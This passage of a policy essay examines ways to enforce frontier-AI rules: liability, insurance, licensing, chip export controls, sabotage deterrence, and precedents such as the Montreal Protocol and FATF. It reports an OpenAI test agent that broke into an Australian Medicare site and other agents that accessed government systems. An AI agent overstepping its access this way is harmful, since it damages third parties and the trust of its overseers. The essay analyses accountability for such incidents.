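The proposal therefore depends on dangerous models causing small accidents before they cause a catastrophe. Weil accepts this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his paper, and in the discussion below it. He also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. To avoid this, he would award higher damages where the precautions that prevent a small accident would also prevent a catastrophe.

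American law is far from allowing such awards. Courts would have to stop requiring malice or recklessness and punish a company for harm that never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $1 billion in damage, a $1 trillion award would be a thousand times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow such awards, and legislation would also warn developers in advance.

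Judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur, which is nearly as hard as the licensing decision, but they would have an actual accident to learn from. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the harm was limited, but a jury could have heard evidence about what the same agents might have done to a hospital or a power company.

### Insurers and executives

Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer, which would probably be more cautious than the developer, agreed to cover it.

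If a policy had to cover the whole $20 trillion, a fair premium would be at least $200 billion and the developer in the example would give up the model, but no insurer could pay a claim that large. If the law required only $1 trillion in cover, a fair premium would be about $10 billion, and the developer would pay it and go ahead with the model. So compulsory insurance can help with serious accidents of an ordinary size, but it does not solve the problem of the largest ones.

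The insurer must also be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Shavell pointed out that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if the premium doesn't depend on how careful the policyholder is. Ramakrishnan cites forthcoming work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw on experience with cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance have limits as ways to make AI safer.

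Governments could also make executives pay personally. This reaches the people who make the decision, but they too can be unable to pay the full damages. An executive who expects to gain $500 million from a launch and has a 1% chance of losing a $2 billion fortune has an expected loss of only $20 million. Companies also often promise to cover their executives' legal costs or buy insurance for them.

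Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower version that looks more useful. Executives would be personally liable after certain catastrophes if they had not hired independent evaluators, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would probably have prevented the harm. Hiring an evaluator costs executives very little compared with losing their fortune, so even a small chance of liability could persuade them to do it.

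Unlike a fine, a prison sentence can't be passed on to insurers or creditors. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get around a ban on superintelligence, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). Penalties this severe could deter some developers that no fine would stop. They could also make staff afraid to write down concerns, and prosecutors would need convincing proof of what each person knew.

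### Regulating the company instead of the model

If a rule applies only to models above a compute threshold, developers have a reason to stay just below it. Covering only models with dangerous skills is worse in one respect, because it gives developers a reason not to test for those skills.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating developers based on how much they spend, for example covering any that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a developer could not escape regulation by running fewer tests or training a smaller model. The rule would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which California's revenue test exempts from the state's heaviest duties.

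The duties could also address stolen research secrets, weak protection against sabotage, and several small models working together. They could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants receive. Ball and Ramakrishnan specify whom to regulate but do not choose among these options.

A developer could try to avoid rules that apply above a certain level of spending by splitting its spending between several companies. Supporters of such rules reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that any attempt would be obvious. They have no good answer to the objection that smaller companies may eventually be able to build very dangerous models too. Strict rules on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international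 cooperation.

Company-wide supervision would make violations easier to detect, because inspectors would see more than a single finished model. To deter a developer that accepts the risk, the regulator would also need the power to impose a large enough penalty or stop the work. Stopping a company that millions of people rely on would be very disruptive, so the regulator would need narrower powers too, such as the power to pause a single training run.

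### The dispute over immunity

On 15 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies wanted an exemption from liability and that Congress should refuse it. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes him as saying that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Six days later, he mocked companies that warn of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a liability shield. He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people", The Blaze reports.

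The companies wanted different things. FedScoop reports that Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This probably means a waiver from competition law, since rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel, and it would not protect Anthropic from lawsuits by the victims of an accident. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Bessent's criticism therefore applies much more fairly to that bill than to Amodei's request.

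The best argument for limiting liability is that unlimited damages could drive companies away from something very useful. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1957, when it limited nuclear power companies' liability for accidents. But those companies also needed licences and insurance. A frontier developer that received immunity without such conditions would lose one of its few financial reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, its expected payment would fall from $10 billion to nothing.

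Bessent is right that immunity would make things worse, but the same example shows that liability does not guarantee safety. He is also right that the companies "can slow down any time they want to", but a company that does may lose customers to rivals that don't.

Legislators have been reluctant to write liability into law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers liable in some cases of mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. In *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) complain that the expert report he then commissioned barely discussed liability. California did later pass a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

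Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, took the same position on autonomous agents in October. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of hacking (quoted in MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). His deputy Scott Kupor pointed to existing product-liability law. But legal experts warn that legislators did not have AI models in mind when they wrote that law or the anti-hacking laws (The News International, *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*).

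In November, the task force appeared to soften its approach. Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes narrower relief, for companies whose reasonable defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. A hospital hit by such an attack has a much stronger claim to leniency than the developer whose agent carried it out.

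The leniency suggested earlier for prompt reports would have to be generous to work. If regulators would otherwise discover one incident in ten, a company that cares only about money will report an incident only if reporting cuts the penalty by more than 90%. The law could still let victims claim compensation and regulators stop the work, so leniency need not mean immunity for the harm itself.

The tools have different effects on a developer that fails to foresee a harm and on one that knowingly accepts the risk.

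| Tool | Developer that fails to foresee the harm | Developer that knowingly accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence liability | Useful if reasonable testing would have revealed the danger, but can discourage written records | Useful for harm it can afford to pay for; weak against a catastrophe |
| Strict liability | Gives it a reason to look for dangers, but also to avoid evidence of what its model caused | Covers the decision to build, but has the same limit on payment |
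| Fines | Useful when they enforce a specific test or report | Can enforce cheap precautions; rarely enough to stop a very profitable model |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Useful mainly after a first accident or a clear warning in law | Can work if smaller accidents are common and courts allow very large awards |
| Compulsory insurance | Useful if the insurer notices what the developer missed | Can work for moderate harm; nobody can insure the worst |
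| Personal liability | Encourages executives to ask questions and hire evaluators | Limited by personal wealth; prison is a stronger threat but needs strong proof |
| Licence | Useful if the regulator has better evidence or asks better questions | The strongest tool, if the regulator can detect unlicensed work and is willing to refuse |
| Company-wide regulation | Useful, because inspectors see testing and internal use as well as finished models | Makes violations easier to detect, but needs a penalty or licence behind it |
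| Leniency for prompt reports | Useful, because other developers learn from the mistake | Little effect on the decision to go on |

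## What can participating states do about developers outside their reach?

Fines and licences work best on a developer that the authorities can inspect and make pay. Most states host no frontier developer, so any they want to regulate is foreign. They can still influence a foreign developer through things it wants from them, such as customers, chips or friendlier laws. If it wants nothing from them, they can only use persuasion or force.

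### A foreign developer that causes harm

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. On the Medicare site, it read internal files and left a small test file on the server. The site held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

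OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

Australia had few laws it could use against OpenAI. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such a breach. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Australia, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argued that governments should consider enforcing laws like this before writing new ones. But the basic Australian offence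 requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that in November it was still unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law.

The government got further by asking questions in public. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

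Kwon also said that OpenAI would now tell affected organisations before it fully understood what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had just alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with at least 29 days for the Medicare breach.

In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create a regulator, require companies to report incidents and let officials test models independently. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer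 need to find a person who intended the break-in. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the June breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

So Australia obtained an apology, testimony and faster warnings without a clear power to punish anyone. OpenAI had reasons to cooperate because it has Australian customers and had been asking the government to relax copyright law for AI training. A developer with no business in Australia could have ignored the inquiry. The new offence might legally apply to such a developer, but to enforce it Australia would have to find assets to seize or persuade another country to extradite someone.

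Governments had stronger powers over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026, users of Musk's social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Several governments acted within weeks.

| Government | First major step in January 2026 | Strongest sanction available |
|---|---|---|
| India | Gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful material and report back | Loss of X's legal protection for what its users post |
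| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January | Keeping the block in place |
| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act | A fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, or a court order to block X |
| California | Opened an investigation, then ordered xAI to stop | Court orders and civil penalties |
| European Union | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act | A fine of 6% of worldwide turnover |

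X first limited image generation on its network to paying users. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and would block such images wherever they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block later that month and Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X promised safeguards. But reporters who tested Grok after the 14 January announcement could still get it to produce some of these images.

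The change came long before any of the investigations could have led to a fine, so fear of being blocked or of further bad publicity probably mattered more. So many governments acted at once that nobody can say which of them caused the change. The governments also relied mostly on laws about online platforms and illegal images, not on laws about frontier AI. The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

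Blocking works on a service that people in the country use. It would not have protected Medicare, because the agent came from a test inside OpenAI, not from a product that Australia could block.

### A developer that moves, or threatens to

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can move its headquarters, train its models abroad or stop selling in that country. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a two-level contest in which governments compete by using AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to help their own industries, while companies act strategically and sometimes try to turn the rules to their own advantage.

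Governments face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. A government that admits models made under any foreign rules invites developers to settle wherever the rules are weakest. It can prevent this by applying its own rules to every model sold in its territory, but if all governments do the same, developers face dozens of conflicting requirements. Lancieri expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs and harmonise their rules. He also expects the high stakes to push countries towards isolation.

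A state can gain from weak rules even when the world loses. Suppose a developer brings its host state $5 billion a year in wages and taxes, and weaker rules would add $8 billion a year in expected harm worldwide (both figures are invented). If another state attracts the developer with weaker rules and bears a tenth of the added harm, it gains $5 billion and loses $0.8 billion. The previous host loses the same $5 billion, so the world gains no income from the move and bears the extra $8 billion in expected harm.

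Participating states can discourage developers from moving abroad by regulating access to their markets. A French developer that moved to Dubai would still have to follow the EU AI Act if it sold its model in the EU. Escaping the Act would mean giving up its EU customers, which would cost most companies far more than a safety test. A rule that depends on where training takes place, such as the cap in the Scher draft, is easier to escape by moving, unless the new host country applies it too.

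There is little evidence that frontier developers relocate to avoid safety rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers might move to places with fewer restrictions, but gives no example of one that has. One of the closest cases is Manus, a start-up that builds agents on other companies' models, which moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. It probably moved more for access to American investors and technology than for weaker safety rules. The move also didn't put it beyond the reach of Chinese regulators, since China's commerce ministry opened a review when Meta agreed to buy the company.

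Withholding a product is more common. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. In 2024, Meta said it would keep its Llama models that handle both images and text out of the EU, and a year later its Llama 4 licence barred companies and individuals based there from using such models directly. Both disputes were mainly over data protection, not the dangers of frontier AI. The EU kept its rules, although users there lost some access.

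It is easier for a developer to threaten to leave a jurisdiction than to leave it. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, but many others had also opposed it, so Kwon's warning may not have been decisive. The governor signed the milder SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI stayed in San Francisco.

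Training is easier to move than a company, because engineers in California can train a model in a data centre in another country. OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Cheap power and local investment are enough to explain that choice, even if the companies had no wish to avoid regulation. But the project shows why a state should regulate the developers based in its territory, wherever their chips are.

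### A developer whose own government will not act

Restricting market access or holding a parliamentary hearing has little effect on a developer that sells mainly at home and has its government's support. Other states can still try to limit its computing power by controlling finished chips, the machines that make them, and computing rented from abroad.

Export controls on chips take effect fastest, but smugglers can get around them. Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly but last longer, because a country without the machines struggles to replace chips that wear out or become obsolete. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted some older equipment since 2023. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has still produced fairly advanced processors with older machines. The controls have made Chinese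 chips scarcer and more expensive, but they have not stopped Chinese developers from training strong models.

Renting computing power was the largest legal gap. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule was not explicit about whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

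BIS closed much of this gap with its new rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power.

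National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". For an H100, this measure is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second (989) multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with (16 bits):

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run models and do experiments, but not enough for frontier training. It could try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several providers. The rule adds together data centres that share a workload, but each provider may know only about its own part.

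The rule also applies to chips already in a data centre. An operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company needs authorisation from BIS, even if the original sale was legal. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign.

The legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no chips or software. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. It now claims that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

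Enforcement has been uneven too. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled American technology. Megaspeed had been in the news for weeks by then, which gave anyone hiding chips ample warning.

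Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* also mentions that Nvidia's B300 chips, one of its newest lines, were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, where they should not have been. Nvidia told data centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A very large data centre could still devote nearly half its capacity to Chinese customers under that limit, so the BIS rule matters more.

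Meanwhile, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China itself. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released that November and reported by Lau, Frame and their co-authors. Tencent was allowed to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon now lists both companies as linked to China's military. As of May, Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

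If all 880,000 chips performed like H100s and ran together at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Tencent's share alone would exceed the 100,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run. A government that wanted to prevent such a run would not normally license the chips.

But the United States was not trying to enforce a treaty, and there is a serious argument for the sales. Nvidia has argued for years that a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, which helps them improve until China no longer needs American chips. If so, selling some chips now preserves American influence for later. The argument is weaker when the chips are good enough to train the models Washington is worried about. Congress is also considering a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop Chinese customers from buying top-end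 chips or using them remotely, with no end date.

Chip controls would be much more effective if China joined an agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the Scher draft, thinks that no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI chips if the United States, China and their close allies all refused to help. This is convincing for almost any holdout. If China stays out, the coalition can probably only slow it down, because China has its own chip industry and a large stock of chips.

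### A model that is already public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every order discussed so far comes too late for that model. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people went on sharing them. Although Meta wanted to limit access, it could not have obeyed an order to recall the model.

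States can still act against a service that uses the model. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone could still download DeepSeek's open weights, and American cloud companies soon offered the model on their own servers. The order still addressed the privacy problem, since a copy running in Italy need not send any data to China. But it would not have protected people from a model with dangerous capabilities, because the model itself remained available.

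Hosting platforms and cloud companies can remove a dangerous model, which makes it harder for casual users to find and for companies to offer openly. Criminals are less likely to be affected. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server with eight H100s. The November rule allows a Chinese company to rent nearly 100 times that many chips, and customer checks will not detect every eight-chip server.

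Punishing a developer for publishing a model could discourage it from publishing the next one. The EU can fine the developer of a systemic-risk model even if the weights are free, which could deter a company that also sells services in Europe. Fines would do little to deter a developer that has no foreign business or whose government wants the model published. Since the harm from a published model can't be undone, participating states have to persuade such a developer before release, keep it from getting enough chips, or prepare for the release. Preparing means testing the model quickly and fixing the software vulnerabilities it can find, which helps regardless of who released it or why.

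### Sanctions and force under the Scher draft

The Scher draft goes furthest in dealing with states that do not sign, since it would apply its limits to everyone. Scher and colleagues favor this because they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere.

The MIRI team would first offer states incentives to join the coalition. Members could use its computing clusters for permitted work, and poorer states would get technical help and funding for part of their monitoring costs. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If this were not enough, members could add broader sanctions and visa bans.

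The draft would also require members to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue that work would risk arrest. The coalition would offer former AI developers paid places in safer research, partly so that holdouts would have to pay more to hire them. These measures are reasonable if a few experts could make a large difference to a small programme, but a ban that covers teaching and publishing would also prohibit a lot of ordinary academic work.

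Members would take increasingly severe "protective actions" against a project that seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, starting with sanctions, then cyberattacks, then seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, they could destroy it. A state that left the agreement would remain subject to these actions. Members would try to limit harm to bystanders.

The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states have responded to holdouts and suspected cheats. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite heavy sanctions, while repeated sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. These are useful precedents for hindering or delaying a project, but poor ones for a plan in which a single failure could be fatal.

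### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States don't need a treaty to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a strategy based on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could dominate them or might lose control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every great power expects this, none has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence.

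They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect enough that they don't attack by mistake.

A threat deters only if the rival expects the sabotage to work. Suppose a government values success at ten times what it would lose if rivals wrecked its project, and q is the chance that they do. It holds back when:

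(1 − q) × 10 < q × 1

This requires q to be above about 91%. A government that thinks superintelligence would be decisive may value it more highly, and would then be harder to deter. Rivals could raise q by attacking more than once, but the government could lower it by keeping copies of the model in several places and hiding some of its chips. Supporters can reply that sabotage doesn't have to end a project, because delaying it by a year at an acceptable risk would give the two sides a year to negotiate.

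Critics also point out that the red line is unclear. AI progress is harder to recognize than a missile launch because it is gradual and much of it happens inside companies. Rivals may act too late if they wait for certainty, or attack an ordinary commercial project if they don't. Governments could reduce this problem by naming a specific trigger, such as AI systems that run AI research with almost no human involvement. But companies already use AI heavily in their research, so inspectors would have to judge how much human involvement was left.

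An attack could also start a war that neither side wanted. The victim might mistake a limited cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a larger one, or feel obliged to retaliate because its public had found out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that governments have many options short of bombing and can agree on how to use them. The US-China incident channel might help a government explain an accident, but an explanation for deliberate sabotage would be much less convincing.

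The threat is probably more credible against a small state, which has fewer ways to retaliate, but it is harder to justify. A treaty doesn't bind states that haven't joined it, and the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A government that doubts the danger would see two powers with most of the world's AI chips attacking a weaker competitor. This suspicion would be hard to dispel because the Scher draft lets either power veto any decision.

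The best reply is that people everywhere would bear the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence, so a state that builds one is not making a purely domestic decision. The United States and China could also seek approval from the UN Security Council, where both are permanent members, though Russia, Britain or France could veto it. Approval would require evidence that other governments could examine, which would slow the response but make an attack based on a mistake less likely.

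## What happened in other fields when some actors ignored the rules?

Governments have usually responded to people who ignore international rules by cutting off trade, publishing lists of offenders or pressing for inspections, rather than by sabotaging or attacking them. Sometimes they noticed nothing for years. Four cases, involving a gas that destroys ozone, money laundering, biological weapons and a deep-sea submersible, help in judging which of these methods might work on frontier AI developers.

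### The Montreal Protocol and a banned gas

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. A country that stayed outside the protocol could have attracted CFC factories and supplied everyone else, so the protocol required members to restrict trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to non-members or import products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it kept to the same limits, which made the restrictions easier to defend against charges of protectionism.

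Each country that joined left the rest with fewer trading partners and a stronger reason to join. Every UN member eventually joined, but trade was not the only reason. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and money from a fund that richer members paid for. South Korea, with its large export industries, is the usual example of a country persuaded by the trade restrictions, while China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed to the fund.

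The restrictions applied to holdouts, not to members that cheated. Members had to stop producing CFCs by 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, had been rising since about 2012. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise to China. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded growing spikes of the gas as polluted air passed over. The scientists used computer models and weather data to work out where this air had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

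Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of the banned chemical in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei, provinces where officials were also hiding air pollution in those years. Eastern China's increase accounted for about 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The study could not locate the rest, and The Conversation (2019) notes that the world's monitoring networks have shortcomings in detecting regional emissions.

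The emissions probably came from new, unreported production, but air samples could not show which industry was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Some sellers told the campaigners they knew it was illegal, while one factory owner told the Times he had only recently learned that it harmed the atmosphere.

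Extra CFC-11 emissions totalled about 28,000 tonnes over 2014–2017, and foam made in those years will leak more CFC-11 for decades. Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimates that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes per year before the rise. The extra emissions probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only a little. Other governments imposed no trade sanctions on China, so emissions probably fell mainly because of publicity and Chinese enforcement.

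### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Assessors from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work. FATF cannot fine anyone, but it publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on its "grey list" have promised to correct these weaknesses under closer monitoring. FATF asks all countries to make extra checks on those on its "black list" and, in the worst cases, to restrict business with them. Banks apply much of the pressure, because customers in a listed country cost more to check and are riskier to serve.

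In the 1990s, Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, openly sold licences to some 400 banks that existed only on paper. Its government knew it was selling secrecy, even if it didn't know who was using it. A Russian central bank official estimated that $70 billion had left Russia through Nauru's banks in 1998 alone, much of it probably to avoid tax. The Financial Action Task Force put Nauru on its first blacklist in 2000 and called for countermeasures in late 2001. Nauru abolished the paper banks and got off the list in 2005. The United States had also moved to cut Nauru off from American banks, so the list may not have been enough on its own.

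The best-known estimate of the lists' effect comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries and found that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion, that is $7.6 billion, more than the largest European fine on the developer in the earlier example. Kida and Paetzold tried to correct for the fact that FATF lists countries that already have problems, some of which investors might have avoided anyway. Some earlier studies found little or no effect.

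Critics say that a country can stay off the lists by passing the recommended laws and filing the right reports while criminals go on moving money. By one estimate, authorities intercept less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds worldwide. Much of the harm from the lists falls on poorer countries, because cautious banks close the accounts of charities and of companies that handle migrants' payments to their families. For many years the United States let people set up companies without naming the real owners, and FATF never listed it. The blacklist has done little to change North Korea, which already had few links to foreign banks.

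### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It gives nobody a right to inspect a suspected site. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. They knew the danger, since they were trying to make the diseases more harmful. Many Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969 but could not easily prove this without inspections.

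In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists accepted the explanation. Ten years later, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Western leaders pressed Moscow in private, and in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation and ordered the work to stop. The programme had continued for 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force.

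A defector and the collapse of the Soviet state did more to change Moscow's conduct than the Biological Weapons Convention did. Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British officials visit its biological sites, but the visits soon ended, and outsiders never got into its main military laboratories. Diplomats later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the system in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work.

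### OceanGate's Titan

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. One of them was Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, the American company that operated the submersible. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how the company gradually abandoned outside oversight.

OceanGate's first submersible had certification from a classification society, an independent organisation that checks vessels against technical standards. But the Coast Guard limits inspected passenger submersibles to a depth of 150 feet, far too shallow for OceanGate's plans. The company asked instead for research-vessel status, which involved very little inspection. Local Coast Guard offices disagreed about whether paying customers could count as researchers. When the Miami office would accept only oceanography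 students, OceanGate went back to the San Francisco office, where it had obtained approval before. It called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists".

OceanGate obtained no certificate for Titan and did not register it anywhere. It asked about registering in the Bahamas, but lost interest after learning that it would need a classification society's approval. In 2017, an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned dives would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush replied he would operate in international waters to avoid the Coast Guard's jurisdiction. According to the Coast Guard's investigators, Rush was wrong, because a vessel owned by an American company remains subject to American law. The authorities could have acted against him but did not.

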